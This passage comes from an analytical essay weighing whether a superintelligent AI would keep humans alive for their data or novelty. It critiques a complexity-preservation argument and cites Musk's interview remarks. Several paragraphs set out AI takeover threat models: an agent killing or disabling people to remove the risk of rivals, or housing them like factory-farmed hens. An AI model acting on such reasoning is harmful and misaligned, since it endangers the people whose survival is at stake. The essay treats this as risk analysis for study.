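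The supplement is also too confident in places. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* states that an AI would keep people only if they were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences. But people would only need to contribute more than the same resources would elsewhere. An agent with a million similar robots might learn more from one odd village than from another robot. This is roughly what Musk meant when he told Patel that an AI would need scope as well as scale.

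Besides sunlight, an agent that is just starting to expand might want the Earth's metals immediately, because an early delay could put it behind its rivals. People are also a risk, since a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. If there were a one in a million chance that the people it spared would create a rival that took half its resources, that risk would cancel the whole benefit in the example. The complexity-preservation post avoids this problem by assuming that the agent has already made itself safe, but the agent could do that by killing or disabling people.

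This reasoning concerns what an ideal agent would have reason to do. A trained system might not do it, just as the language-model agents often ignored solutions that would have completed their tasks. The post suggests testing current models for a preference for complexity. Such a test would also have to show that the preference is for useful data, and that the model would give up something to keep the data's source intact.

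### Kept, but not free or well

Chickens survive as a species because they are useful, but an agent that wants eggs doesn't need them to be happy. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* points out that factory farms keep hens in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that they can't walk. An AI that kept people for their data would have a similar reason to house them with as few resources as possible and breed the ones who produced the most.

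A commenter on the complexity-preservation post asked whether an AI might do better with people "toiling in the creativity salt mines" than with a free and happy society. The reply was that interference contaminates the data. That concern would give an AI a reason not to force people into the mines only if it wanted to study undisturbed behaviour. It would also give the AI a reason not to help people, and an AI that avoided all interference would not offer a cure during an epidemic.

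The AI might not keep anybody alive. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a third page of the supplement, suggests that an AI which valued its own history could preserve brains or store a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. It describes the most plausible way for people to continue as distant aliens buying a copy of this record and running the humans in it for their own purposes, which it doesn't consider a happy outcome.

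Musk's analogy with chimpanzees is no more reassuring. He pointed out to Patel that people have chosen to protect chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. In a December 2026 interview, which the Chinese site Huxiu published as *Musk's Latest Interview* (2026), he said a superintelligence might see human wars and alliances the way people see fights between groups of chimpanzees, and just take notes.

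The complexity-preservation post offers similar evidence, arguing that human societies have grown more protective of nature as they have grown more powerful. Its examples include shielding the people of the Nicobar Islands from outside contact and sterilising Mars probes. The probes do support the argument, since scientists want to study Mars without contaminating it. But people protect islanders and chimpanzees largely because they care about them or think they have rights. Likewise, the pressure on farms to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens. An AI that valued humanity only as a source of data would lack those motives.

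### When the objective is about people

Data about people is useful to an AI whose objective refers to them. In the December interview, Musk recalled someone at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico proposing that an AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, as long as nobody harms anybody else. Musk called this a good idea. An AI with that objective would have to know what people want to do and what prevents them from doing it.

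Very little of this data would be novel. Most people want to eat, sleep and see their friends, and an AI would hardly be surprised to learn that a particular wheelchair user can't open a particular door. That fact would still be valuable because the AI could respond by fixing the door, but an AI that sought the most interesting data might never ask about the door.

Returns also diminish much more slowly. If a waiter knows that 60% of customers want tea and 40% want coffee, serving tea to everyone gets 60% of the orders right. Asking each customer gets them all right, so each answer adds 0.4 of a correct order on average. The millionth answer is worth as much as the first, because other people's orders don't reveal what this customer wants. An agent that serves individuals therefore needs data from each of them, even after it has polled enough people to estimate the average well.

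Alexander's order-following AI is in the same position because it has to find out what the person giving an order means. Both kinds of AI would still have a reason to pay attention to people after people became familiar.

An objective that refers to people does not always favour keeping them. If everyone died, an AI that maximised the total freedom of living people would score zero, but one that minimised the number of unmet wishes could get a perfect score.
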